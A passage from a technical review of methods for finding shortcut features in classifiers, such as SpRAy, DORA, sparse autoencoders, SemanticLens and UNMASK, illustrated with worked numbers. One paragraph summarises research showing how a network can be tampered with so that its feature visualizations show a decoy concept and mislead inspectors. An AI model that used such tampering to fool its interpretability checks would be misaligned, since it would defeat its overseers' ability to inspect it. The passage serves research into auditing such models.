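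Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut and 98% of the other class had the opposite value, so each class contained ten exceptions. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other contained ten exceptions. Eight of each ten exceptions were used for training and two for validation.

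The shortcuts were highly damaging. On the symmetric Squares, the network was right on 97.5% of the validation images but only 1.8% of the worst group in a balanced test set.

Delzer and Bender report how many images SpRAy assigned to each group and what share of them belonged there. The table converts these shares into image counts for the classes with ten exceptions.

| Dataset and class | Images assigned to the exceptions | Correct |
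|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 11 | 9 |

In each of these classes, SpRAy found six to ten of the ten exceptions. The worst result, for people who were not smiling, came mainly from false alarms, since 24 of the 30 images assigned to the group did not belong there. The table omits the cases where SpRAy produced no usable labels, which were both versions of CelebA Blond, the asymmetric version of Smiling, and the healthy class in the symmetric Camelyon17. (The paper's text names the symmetric version of Smiling instead, but its tables show that it was the asymmetric one.) On Follicles, where the groups were much larger, 63% to 97%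 of the images assigned to each group belonged there.

Larger groups were not always easier to separate. In the asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy class had 250 images of each colour cast, but only about two thirds of the labels were correct, compared with 99% for the same even split in Squares. The simplicity of the shortcut seems to have mattered more than how evenly the groups were split.

An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut should also expect worse results than these. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on maps of the samples. They tried many settings and network layers, and they knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce some of the clusters.

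In some failures, the outlier search revealed other features. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar, and in the symmetric version these images all happened to be in the healthy class. They stood out more than the images with the unusual colour cast, so the map showed the bar instead of the dominant shortcut. In CelebA Blond, the samples often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks depended on these features, but a developer who finds a rare artifact could easily stop looking before finding the dominant shortcut.

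Label quality also affects attempts to repair the network. On the symmetric Smiling data, average accuracy over the four groups was 51.3% before correction. A gradient penalty along the artifact's direction raised it to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. These differences are uncertain because the researchers chose the settings using validation groups with only two exceptions each, so one image changes a group's accuracy by 50 points. On the symmetric Squares data, for example, the same correction reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels but only 79.6% with the true ones.

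Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which does not need these labels, reached 79.6% on the symmetric Smiling data. It alters each picture until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the person's expression has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture joins the training data under its original label. These pictures serve as exceptions to the shortcut, so the method can work even when the original data contain none. But it depends on a teacher that can tell a changed expression from a changed watermark, and in this study the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data.

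## Which other shortcuts escape?

### Shortcuts that look like ordinary features

Unlike watermarks and rulers, many shortcuts are not foreign to the task. Bykov and colleagues plotted how strongly ResNet18's "Siberian husky" output responded to ImageNet's validation pictures and found high scores for pictures with snowy backgrounds, which they called a potential spurious correlation. But snow is a normal part of outdoor scenes, and ImageNet has classes for dogsleds, skis and snowmobiles, so a network has good reasons to recognise it.

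A neuron for snow therefore may not be an outlier. Its maximally activating pictures also contain dogs, trees and sleds, which activate many other neurons in the layer, so the snow neuron is closer to those neurons. A search by relevance among husky pictures might find that the network uses the snow neuron in only some of them, as with the ruler neuron among the melanomas. But the network would probably use neurons for grass, harnesses and sofas only occasionally too, so the snow neuron would not stand out from these. Bykov and colleagues did not look for a snow neuron, so we don't know how much one would stand out.

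Even if a search flagged the neuron, a person might dismiss it, because snow around a husky looks right. The remedy is to measure the feature's effect on the prediction instead of judging how odd it looks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces which internal features contribute to a class, and finds that a vision transformer gives considerable weight to graffiti when it recognises freight cars, where graffiti is as normal as snow is around a husky. However, the researchers examined seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had already reported to have spurious correlations, so they knew in advance which classes to check.

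### Shortcuts that nobody can see in the example pictures

A person can recognise a watermark in a neuron's example pictures, but not a slight change in brightness. When Pahde and colleagues searched for a brightness shift in chest X-rays, no neuron stood out.

The networks did represent the change in brightness. Pahde and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations, and these could separate brightened X-rays from normal ones with an AUC of 1.0 in all four VGG16 layers they tested, all four blocks of ResNet50 and the last layer of the vision transformer. They used prototypes to find the relevant neurons, 89 and 143, but the example pictures did not show the brightness. A slightly brighter X-ray looks like an ordinary X-ray with a different exposure, so someone asked to name what several of them share will probably name the heart or the ribs.

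One remedy would be to compare simple measurements, such as average brightness, contrast and sharpness, between a neuron's example pictures and the rest of the class. This would reveal the change in brightness, but someone has to think of each measurement first. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a method that does not require naming the shortcut. It trains a detector to extract what samples of different classes have in common when the model assigns them all to the same class. This works only if the model makes such mistakes on the available data, which may include few healthy patients with unusually bright X-rays.

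Once developers have found the brightness shortcut, they can largely correct it. When every test image was brightened, correction by conditional projection raised ResNet50's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.76. Its accuracy on normal images stayed at 0.81.

### Shortcuts missing from the reference dataset

Example pictures are misleading when the reference dataset lacks the neuron's concept, as with CLIP's Star Wars neuron. Similarly, a search by relevance misses a neuron that responds only to an artifact if no reference picture contains that artifact, because the neuron's relevance is then zero on every picture.

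People can recognise the Star Wars neuron's concept in synthetic images because they know the films. If a neuron responded to a tag that only one hospital uses, its synthetic image might look like meaningless strokes to anyone who had never seen the tag.

Work by Geirhos and colleagues suggests further reasons for caution. Synthetic images optimized to activate a neuron usually activate it far more strongly than any photograph does, and one of their methods for tampering with a network exploits this gap. Suppose a neuron never exceeds 10 on photographs but reaches 40 during the optimization. An attacker can add a component that stays inactive until the activation passes 10. This component has no effect on photographs, but it can steer the optimization towards any image the attacker chooses.

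Another method adds a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguished synthetic images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on one neuron's response for photographs and another's for synthetic images. A neuron can then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Applying this method to the whole output layer of Inception-V1 reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

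Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, even when nobody has tampered with the network, the pictures that produce a neuron's maximum and minimum activation are not enough to guarantee correct predictions about new inputs. For neural networks in general, they can't guarantee a correct answer even to whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires strong additional knowledge about the function the neuron computes. For example, suppose two neurons both reach their maximum of 10 on the same picture of a ruler and their minimum of 0 on the same blank picture. On an ordinary photograph with a straight edge, the first has an activation of 8 and the second an activation of 1. A person who sees only the two extreme pictures can't tell which neuron responds to most photographs and which responds only to rulers.

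This result concerns the worst case, and synthetic images may still be informative for many neurons. It also applies more directly to a person interpreting the images than to DORA's distances, which are based on each neuron's responses to the images made for other neurons as well as its own. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise combining them with real samples. Researchers looking for shortcuts can therefore use synthetic images to find candidates, then test each candidate on photographs with and without the suspected feature.

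### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns. If one of these patterns is a shortcut, the others can hide it. In the table's example, one neuron responds to both rulers and ragged borders, and three others in its layer respond to borders, colours and textures. Half of the mixed neuron's maximally activating pictures show rulers and half show borders. The table gives the average responses of all four neurons to the pictures chosen for the mixed neuron and for the border neuron.

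| Inputs chosen for | Mixed neuron | Border neuron | Colour neuron | Texture neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Border neuron | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The rows for the mixed neuron and the border neuron have a cosine of 0.94, so their layer-wise Extreme-Activation distance is only 0.17. The earlier neuron that responded only to rulers was 0.71 from the border neuron. The mixed neuron would look like a normal border neuron, although it carries the same information about rulers as the ruler-only neuron.

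Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that none of the distances they compared can account for a neuron having several meanings. They note that high variance in the responses before averaging may indicate a mixed neuron. In the example, the border neuron responds with 4 to half of the mixed neuron's pictures and with 0 to the other half. One could therefore split each neuron's pictures into groups and compare the groups separately, but Bykov and colleagues leave the problem to future research.

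### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network can also represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Researchers call this superposition. The table shows how two neurons, which can take negative values, could represent three concepts.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ragged border | 1 | 0 |
| Dark colour | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ruler | −0.5 | −0.87 |

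A later layer reads a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's row and adding up the results. For a picture with only a ruler, this gives 1 for the ruler and −0.5 each for the border and the dark colour, so the later layer can identify the ruler by ignoring negative values. If the border and the dark colour occur together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

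No neuron here stands for the ruler, so no search over neurons can isolate it. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions from the activations alone. It first multiplies the activations **a** by a matrix to get a score for each of a large number of features. In the top-*k* version, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses, it keeps only the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix then reconstructs the activations from the remaining scores:

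$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. With three features and *k* set to 1, the rows of the table would be a perfect solution. The ruler would then have its own feature, and a person could inspect the pictures that activate it.

Real features are less tidy. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a related method on ImageNet pictures with various settings. Allowing more features, or more of them to be active at once, made the reconstruction more accurate but the features harder to interpret.

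### Can an outlier search use these features?

Pahde and colleagues suggest looking for shortcuts among the features of a sparse autoencoder, but leave this to future work. No one seems to have published a test of whether known shortcuts stand out when such features are clustered or ranked with an outlier detector.

There is reason to doubt that the search by relevance would work without changes. It finds outliers only if the model uses most of the units in similar ways, while a sparse autoencoder's features are rarely active. Suppose two features are active independently of each other, in shares *p* and *q* of the pictures, and contribute equally whenever they are active. The cosine between their columns is then

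$$\cos = \frac{pq}{\sqrt{p}\sqrt{q}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

If two independent features are each active in 2% of the pictures, their cosine similarity is 0.02 and the distance between them is 0.98. If one of them is instead a ruler feature that is active in 13% of the pictures, the distance is 0.95. Nearly all the features are therefore far apart, and the ruler feature is slightly closer to the others than they are to each other. Real features are not independent, so those for borders and colours might still form groups, but it would take an experiment to show whether the groups are clear enough.

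The number of features is another obstacle. If 1% of the neurons in a 512-neuron layer are flagged, a person has five or six to inspect. Chen and colleagues chose 6,144 features for their related method, so flagging 1% would leave 61 to inspect.

*BlueGlass* (2025) found a likely shortcut in another way, by looking through the 64 examples that most strongly activate each sparse feature. It applied a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects in pictures, and one feature responded to hands. The researchers suggest that the model may use a hand as a clue to an object, but the examples show only what activates the feature, not whether a detection depends on it.

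Chen and colleagues use the connections between features in a cross-layer transcoder. This model resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reconstruct what later layers compute, so its weights show how strongly one feature feeds another. They multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active, because large weights can also link largely unrelated features that rarely occur together.

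To check that these connections matter, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten features most strongly connected to each class with their average values. The table shows the mean accuracy.

| Model | Original | Ten random features replaced | Ten strongest features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

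One method finds shortcuts by comparing the strength of the connection between two features with how often they are active together. A feature that strongly supports a class but rarely occurs with it is suspicious. The feature does not have to be unlike the others, so the method could also catch something as ordinary as snow. But it would not flag a chest drain that appears in every X-ray of a collapsed lung, because the drain and the class often occur together.

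Chen and colleagues believe their work is the first aimed at finding spurious correlations without domain knowledge. DORA and heatmap clustering had the same aim years earlier, although a person still had to judge what those methods found.

### Vision transformers and language models

Most convolutional networks apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a high activation means that a neuron's pattern is present and zero means that it is absent. The neurons in the last layer of a vision transformer have no ReLU after them and can be strongly negative. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of −4 when a timestamp is present, and its weight for "disease" is −1.5. The timestamp then adds 6 to the "disease" score. The pictures that activate the neuron most would show something else, because the timestamp makes its activation negative.

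One could inspect the pictures with the lowest activations too, but that doubles the work. Using relevance instead avoids the problem, because the contribution in the example is positive. Pahde and colleagues used relevance to search the last layer of their vision transformers, and the prototypes revealed the brightness shift but not the timestamp.

A linear classifier trained on labelled pictures could nevertheless detect the timestamp from that layer with an AUC of 0.99, compared with only 0.86 for pacemakers. The layer therefore contained the information, and the method failed to find a timestamp prototype because of how it grouped the predictions.

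Bykov and colleagues tested DORA's distances on two vision transformers, but only on their output neurons. For one of them, ViT, the layer-wise natural distance correlated at 0.58 with human measures of meaning, the highest of the eight ImageNet networks. This result does not apply to hidden neurons, because output neurons have known classes and a high value is always evidence for the class.

Another option is to examine tokens instead of neurons. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each one as a token. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that discards tokens to find the ones that strongly influence the prediction, then checks whether the model relies on parts of the picture other than the object. It also identifies ImageNet classes in which several models often rely on such parts. The method suits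 a watermark or a timestamp, but a change in brightness affects every patch, so no particular token would reveal it.

Neither Bykov and colleagues nor Pahde and colleagues searched a language model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that earlier work had used sparse autoencoders to find highly interpretable features in language models, so there are features to search. But some of the problems are worse in text. A classifier may rely on negation words such as "not" to decide that two sentences contradict each other, and these words are even more ordinary than snow. Synthetic inputs are also harder to make, because feature visualization changes an image in many tiny steps, and words can't be changed that gradually.

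### Shortcuts learned from a handful of pictures

Some shortcuts hardly appear in the data, the opposite extreme from a dominant shortcut. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few examples a network needs to learn one. They added a pattern, such as a small square in the corner or faint noise across the whole picture, to a few pictures of one class in MNIST, Fashion (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures.

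To measure the effect, they added the same pattern to test pictures and calculated the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. For the strongest noise pattern, this share increased significantly when only one to three training pictures contained it. Noise across the whole picture was generally easier to learn than a small patch.

Accuracy on normal test pictures hardly changed. On MNIST, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the networks, whether or not they were trained on the pattern. Accuracy on pictures with the pattern fell more noticeably once the training set included about 10 to 100 examples of it.

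The researchers also tried natural features, using a dataset of objects in six contexts, such as autumn or water. They removed every training picture with a certain context, then put back a few from a single class. If the only autumn pictures show airplanes, for instance, the network may mistake a bear in an autumn forest for an airplane. In five of nine trials, ten pictures were enough to significantly increase these errors.

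An outlier search has little chance of finding a shortcut this rare. Suppose three of 60,000 training pictures have a watermark, and a researcher draws a reference dataset of 10,000 from them at random. The chance that it contains even one of the three is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 \approx 42\%$$

At most three of the 50 natural inputs for a watermark neuron would then show the watermark. Clustering the samples on the full training set would include all three pictures, but they would be hard to tell from other unusual pictures. If the network had a neuron devoted to the watermark, a synthetic image could in principle reveal it without any of these pictures.

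Yang and colleagues therefore looked for remedies during training. Adding random noise to the inputs or penalizing large weights made the networks less sensitive to the pattern without much loss of accuracy, but neither completely prevented them from learning it. Two methods for removing the influence of the affected pictures after training were not effective.

### The same artifact in different layers

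A search usually covers one layer, and an artifact that is obvious in one layer may be hard to find in another. Pahde and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from four layers of VGG16 to find pictures with artifacts. The table shows the average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every picture with the artifact above every picture without it.

| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker | Timestamp | Ruler |
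|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The classifier barely detects the pacemaker in layer 4 but finds it easily in layer 10. It detects the timestamp best in layer 4 and worst in layer 13. A timestamp consists of simple, sharp shapes that an early layer can detect, while recognising a pacemaker probably requires combining several shapes. The network still relied on the timestamp, so the information must have passed through layer 13 in a form that was harder to separate.

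These scores measure how well a classifier with labelled examples can find an artifact, not whether the artifact's neurons stand out. But a search without labels is unlikely to do better in a layer where a trained classifier struggles. Bykov and colleagues searched only one layer near the end of each network, where an artifact like the timestamp could be hardest to detect.

The obvious remedy is to search several layers, but this multiplies the work because each class needs its own search in each layer. For the eight skin lesion classes, searching all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 would produce 104 maps to inspect. Searching only the four layers in the table would produce 32, and each of the three artifacts has an average precision of at least 0.85 in one of those layers.

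## What can find a shortcut that is not an outlier?

An outlier search compares neurons or predictions only with others from the same network, so it can miss a shortcut such as the dark frame around every melanoma picture. To notice the frame, researchers have to compare the network with something outside it, such as the meanings of words, a person's judgement, edited inputs or a second dataset. PCX's prototypes can also reveal common shortcuts, but a person has to judge each one.

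### Classes that a network treats as similar

Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023), in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, look for pairs of classes that a network treats alike although their meanings differ. They use output neurons, which have known classes, and compute two distances for each pair. The functional distance is DORA's pairwise Extreme-Activation distance, based on ten photographs per output. The semantic distance comes from the WordNet tree. If *l* is the number of steps from the root of the tree and *a* is the closest common ancestor of classes *i* and *j*, it is

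$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{2\,l(a)}{l(i)+l(j)}$$

Two classes that are each eight steps from the root have a distance of 0.125 if their common ancestor is seven steps down, and 0.75 if it is two steps down.

The method converts both distances to percentiles and subtracts the functional percentile from the semantic one to get a contrast score. For example, a pair at the 1st percentile of functional distance and the 80th percentile of semantic distance has a score of 0.79. A person then inspects the pairs with the highest scores.

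To test the ranking, Bykov and colleagues used 21 outputs of GoogLeNet and 22 of DenseNet-161 that detect Chinese watermarks. These outputs form 210 pairs in GoogLeNet and 231 in DenseNet-161, out of 499,500 in each network. The researchers shortlisted the 2.5% of pairs with the smallest functional distance, about 12,500, and ranked them by contrast.

| Pairs inspected | Watermark pairs found, GoogLeNet | Watermark pairs found, DenseNet-161 |
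|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

Ten thousand pairs drawn at random from the whole network would contain only four or five watermark pairs. Much of the gain over such a draw comes from the shortlist, since 10,000 pairs make up 80% of it. If the shortlist were in random order, its first 5,000 pairs would contain on average at least 21 watermark pairs for GoogLeNet and 17 for DenseNet-161, so ranking the shortlist by contrast roughly doubled the yield at best.

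The method's new discoveries are more convincing. The researchers inspected 1,000 high-contrast pairs in DenseNet-161, this time from the closest 1%. They attributed 32% of the pairs to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to shared artifacts. Many other pairs simply looked alike, such as "waffle iron" and "manhole cover".

One pair was "diaper" and "rocking chair", which the network linked because many training pictures of rocking chairs show children. Adding a child to a picture of a chair shifted the prediction towards "rocking chair". The network also linked "reel" with "coho", a fish, through pictures of fishermen, and it assigned a fish label to a picture of a fisherman that contained no fish. Nobody had reported either shortcut before.

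The contrast score for "diaper" and "rocking chair" was only 0.35. Since the functional percentile was at most 0.01, these classes must be closer together in WordNet than nearly two thirds of all pairs. So a large difference in meaning is not a reliable sign of a shortcut.

This method would miss the frame around the melanomas, because it needs a second class that shares the feature. It would also tend to overlook snow shared by two breeds of sled dog, because similarity between the breeds seems natural. But it can find a shortcut that isn't rare. If every carton and every safe had a watermark, their outputs would probably be even more alike.

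### Concepts that do not belong to the task

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* extends the comparison with human meaning to hidden neurons. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, usually about 30, and crops them to the relevant area. A model such as CLIP turns the crops into vectors, and their average, ϑ, represents the neuron. The same model turns descriptions such as "palm tree" into vectors that SemanticLens can compare with ϑ.

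The user writes one list of valid concepts for the task and another of spurious ones. A neuron's alignment with a list *C* is

$$a_C = \max_{c \in C}\left[\cos(\vartheta, c) - \cos(\vartheta, c_0)\right]$$

where *c* with index 0 is the vector for an empty description. Suppose the frame neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "dark frame", 0.18 with "ragged border" and 0.20 with the empty description. Its alignment is 0.10 with the spurious list and −0.02 with the valid one. If nobody had thought of listing frames, it might fit neither list, and a person would then inspect it as an unexpected neuron. The method also computes relevances, so that the person can start with the neurons that matter most for the class.

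In a ResNet50, this inspection revealed neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks that contributed to the class "ox". All three features often accompany oxen in the training pictures. The researchers then generated pictures that contained spurious features but no ox. When the pictures contained only one feature (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), their "ox" scores were easy to tell from those of real ox pictures, with AUCs above 0.98. Testing each feature separately would have understated the problem, because when the pictures combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions in more than half of them.

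The researchers also examined 26 other ImageNet classes. For every class, the network relied partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver".

SemanticLens does not compare neurons with one another, so it could find the frame even if the network used it consistently. But it depends on example pictures that make the concept visible, so it would probably still miss an X-ray's brightness. Neurons with several meanings also tend to fit both lists poorly, which leaves a person more neurons to inspect.

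The labels may also miss part of a shortcut. In the skin-lesion network, the researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in a late layer because those 40 responded to spurious concepts. Adding a red tint to the pictures still lowered accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%, so the remaining neurons must also have carried information about redness. Only retraining on pictures with added artifacts made the network much less sensitive.

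*WASP* (2024) looks for foreign concepts in a classifier's weights instead of its activations. It applies to classifiers built on models such as CLIP, which represent words as vectors. During training, the weights for a class move away from the vector for the class name and towards vectors for spurious attributes. The method ranks concepts by how strongly they activate the class and reports the highest-ranking ones that fall outside the meaning of the classes. If "frame" ranked just below "melanoma", the method would report it as a likely shortcut. The method should not need any melanoma pictures without a frame, but it does need a word for the shortcut.

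### Judging the important features one by one

Another approach is to have people judge each of the features that matter most for a class. Singla and Feizi did this with individual neurons in Salient ImageNet, where people decided whether each neuron responded to the object itself or to something else.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* replaced the neurons with principal components computed for each class, which avoids the laborious work of marking spurious features pixel by pixel. The components pick out different groups of pictures within a class. They revealed leaves as a spurious feature for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike". Earlier work with neurons had reported no spurious features for these three classes.

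The people who judge the components do not need to guess the shortcut in advance, but they have to examine several components for every class. Principal components also describe variation, so no component would isolate the leaves if they contributed equally to every koala picture.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, use a language model as the judge and examine CLIP's weights. CLIP's image model contains attention heads, which pass information between parts of the picture. A matrix *W* determines what information each head passes on, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

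$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part reads the input along the direction *u* and writes to the output along the direction *v*, with strength σ. If an input has a value of 2 along *u* and σ is 3, this part contributes 6 along *v*. Setting σ to zero removes that contribution and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

To describe a direction *v*, an algorithm searches a dictionary of 1.35 million concepts. It picks the closest concept, subtracts that concept's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, favouring concepts related to those already chosen. The description of one direction included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The only image data the method needs is an average over a set of pictures, which corrects for a general offset between CLIP's image and text vectors.

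The last four layers contain 4,096 such directions. The language model, GPT-5-mini, read their descriptions and rated from 1 to 5 how closely each related to "background" or "location". Gentile and colleagues switched off every direction rated 3 or more. They tested the result on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds on backgrounds that may not match the bird's habitat.

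| Parts of CLIP switched off | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen by the language model | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The correction worked well, but the researchers had told the language model which kind of feature was spurious, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have discovered the problem itself. The directions also describe features CLIP can represent, but they don't show which classes depend on those features.

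The chest-drain experiment by Fel and colleagues came closer to a search for an unknown shortcut, because the language model did not need a hint about tubes. It also shows that a judge can recognise a shortcut present throughout a class, as the drains were.

### Features that are common among the top results

CLIP and similar models can also rank pictures by how well they match a query, such as "person". Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for features that are unusually common among the highest-ranked pictures. They start with a collection of pictures that all show the queried concept. One model writes a caption for each picture, another extracts features such as "smiling" or "black shirt" from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms. The score for a feature *e* is the difference between two shares:

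$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The researchers compare the share of captions that mention the feature among the top pictures with the share in the whole collection. They generally report differences that are statistically significant and at least five percentage points.

Parent and colleagues prove that the captions do not have to be perfect. If the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that contain it and in a share β of those that don't, the expected difference in mentions between the top pictures and all pictures is α − β times the true difference. Suppose 60% of the top pictures and 40% of all pictures show a smile, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The captions then mention smiles for 46% of the top pictures and 34% of all pictures. The difference shrinks from 20 to 12 percentage points but keeps its direction.

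However, the proof assumes that the captioner has the same error rates in both sets. Suppose 40% of the pictures in each set contain smiles, but the captioner more often reports smiles that aren't there in the kind of picture that the other model ranks highly. If β is 0.3 among the top pictures and 0.1 overall, the captions again mention smiles in 46% of the top pictures and 34% of pictures overall, although there is no real difference.

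When the researchers searched a set of faces for "person" with a model called AIMv2, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole set. Asian men were 16.9 points more common, and smiling people 12.3 points. The researchers then checked 15 differences, found with several models, on a second set of faces, and 14 were in the same direction.

The paper's headline result is a mean AUC of 0.93 for a classifier trained to use a picture's similarity to 16 of the features to predict whether the picture would be in the top 5%. The AUC is not the share of shortcuts found. For jewellery, it was 0.93 with 16 features but only 0.56 with two. The best competing method reached 0.80 with 16. The features therefore help explain the ranking, though some agreement is likely because CLIP provides both the ranking and the similarities.

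The test on Waterbirds is weaker because it shows that the captions often mention water and trees, but not that a model relies on them.

This method would miss the dark frame. If every melanoma picture has one, the share of pictures with a frame is 100% both among the top pictures and in the whole collection, so the difference is zero. Adding benign lesions to the collection would make the frame stand out, but every legitimate sign of melanoma would stand out too.

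### Testing a suspected cue by removing it

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for shortcuts in text classifiers and test whether the model uses them. In their main task, the model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes possible cues as rules that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains 'never'". The cues then go through three tests:

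- **Correlation with a label.** The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears as when it doesn't. The association has to be statistically significant in two separate parts of the data.
- **Errors when the cue is misleading.** The researchers take sentences that contain the cue but have a different correct label. They check whether the model predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for sentences without the cue.
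- **Removal of the cue.** A language model rewrites the sentences without the cue but with the same meaning. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The last test measures the average change in the probability of the label *y* between the original text *x* and the edited text *x′*:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\right]$$

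If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the change is −0.15. If the average drop is statistically significant and larger than 0.03, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the model uses the cue.

They selected ten cues and confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. One cue, which combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01 but no confirmed effect on either model. A cue's strong correlation in the data therefore does not show that a model relies on that cue. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the correct label, so the removal test is fairly reliable.

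The researchers also used the rules to correct a classifier of toxic comments. They retrained BERT's output layer on groups balanced by cue and label, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Cues from simple word statistics that passed the same correlation test gave 68.2%. With another correction method, the word statistics did better, giving 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the full search.

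The search needs no human annotation, but it can only find cues that a rule can express, which excludes topic and style. When several cues occur together, the edits remove them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each one.

The method would probably also miss a cue that appears in every contradiction. An optional filter discards rules that cover too much of a class, because they may define the class rather than be spurious. Even without this filter, the second test needs examples that have the cue but a different label, which don't exist if the cue appears only in contradictions. The removal test doesn't need such examples, so the method could still find the cue if it skipped the second test.

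### The same neurons on a second dataset

*Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) compares each neuron's behaviour on the original data with its behaviour on data where the shortcut may no longer go with the same class. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the original data, so the shortcut is present in every picture. The second dataset shuffles the colours among the digits.

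The method computes a neuron's average activation for each class in both datasets. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists of averages, the neuron's spurious score is

$$S = 1 - |\rho|$$

The table gives invented averages for two neurons and four digits. The digit 0 is green in the original data, and the digit 1 is green after the shuffle.

| Digit | Green neuron, original | Green neuron, shuffled | Shape neuron, original | Shape neuron, shuffled |
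|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The shape neuron ranks the digits in the same order both times, so ρ is 1 and its score is 0. For the green neuron, ρ is −0.4 and the score is 0.6. A weakness of the formula is that it ignores the sign of ρ, so a neuron whose order was exactly reversed would also score 0.

In the trained network, neuron 4 responded most to green zeros. After the shuffle, it responded to other digits, and its highest activations were still 91% as strong as before. A person comparing the top pictures from both datasets can recognise that the neuron detects green.

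A high score does not always indicate a shortcut. When Sarkar and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, the scores were high, but sketches lack colour and differ from photographs in many other ways. A drop in accuracy doesn't always come from a shortcut either. A network's accuracy fell by about 10% on a newer version of CIFAR-10, but what its neurons responded to changed little. The researchers found many mislabelled and difficult pictures in the newer version.

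The user needs a second labelled dataset in which the shortcut is not linked to the class, but does not need to guess what the shortcut is. Pictures from a clinic whose camera adds no frame could reveal the melanoma shortcut. If the second clinic used the same camera, the frame neuron would behave the same way on both datasets and the method would miss the shortcut.

### Which methods would catch a shortcut used in every sample?

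Most of the papers did not test this, so the table is largely inferred from how the methods work. The exceptions are the tests on coloured digits and chest drains, where the shortcut was present throughout a class.

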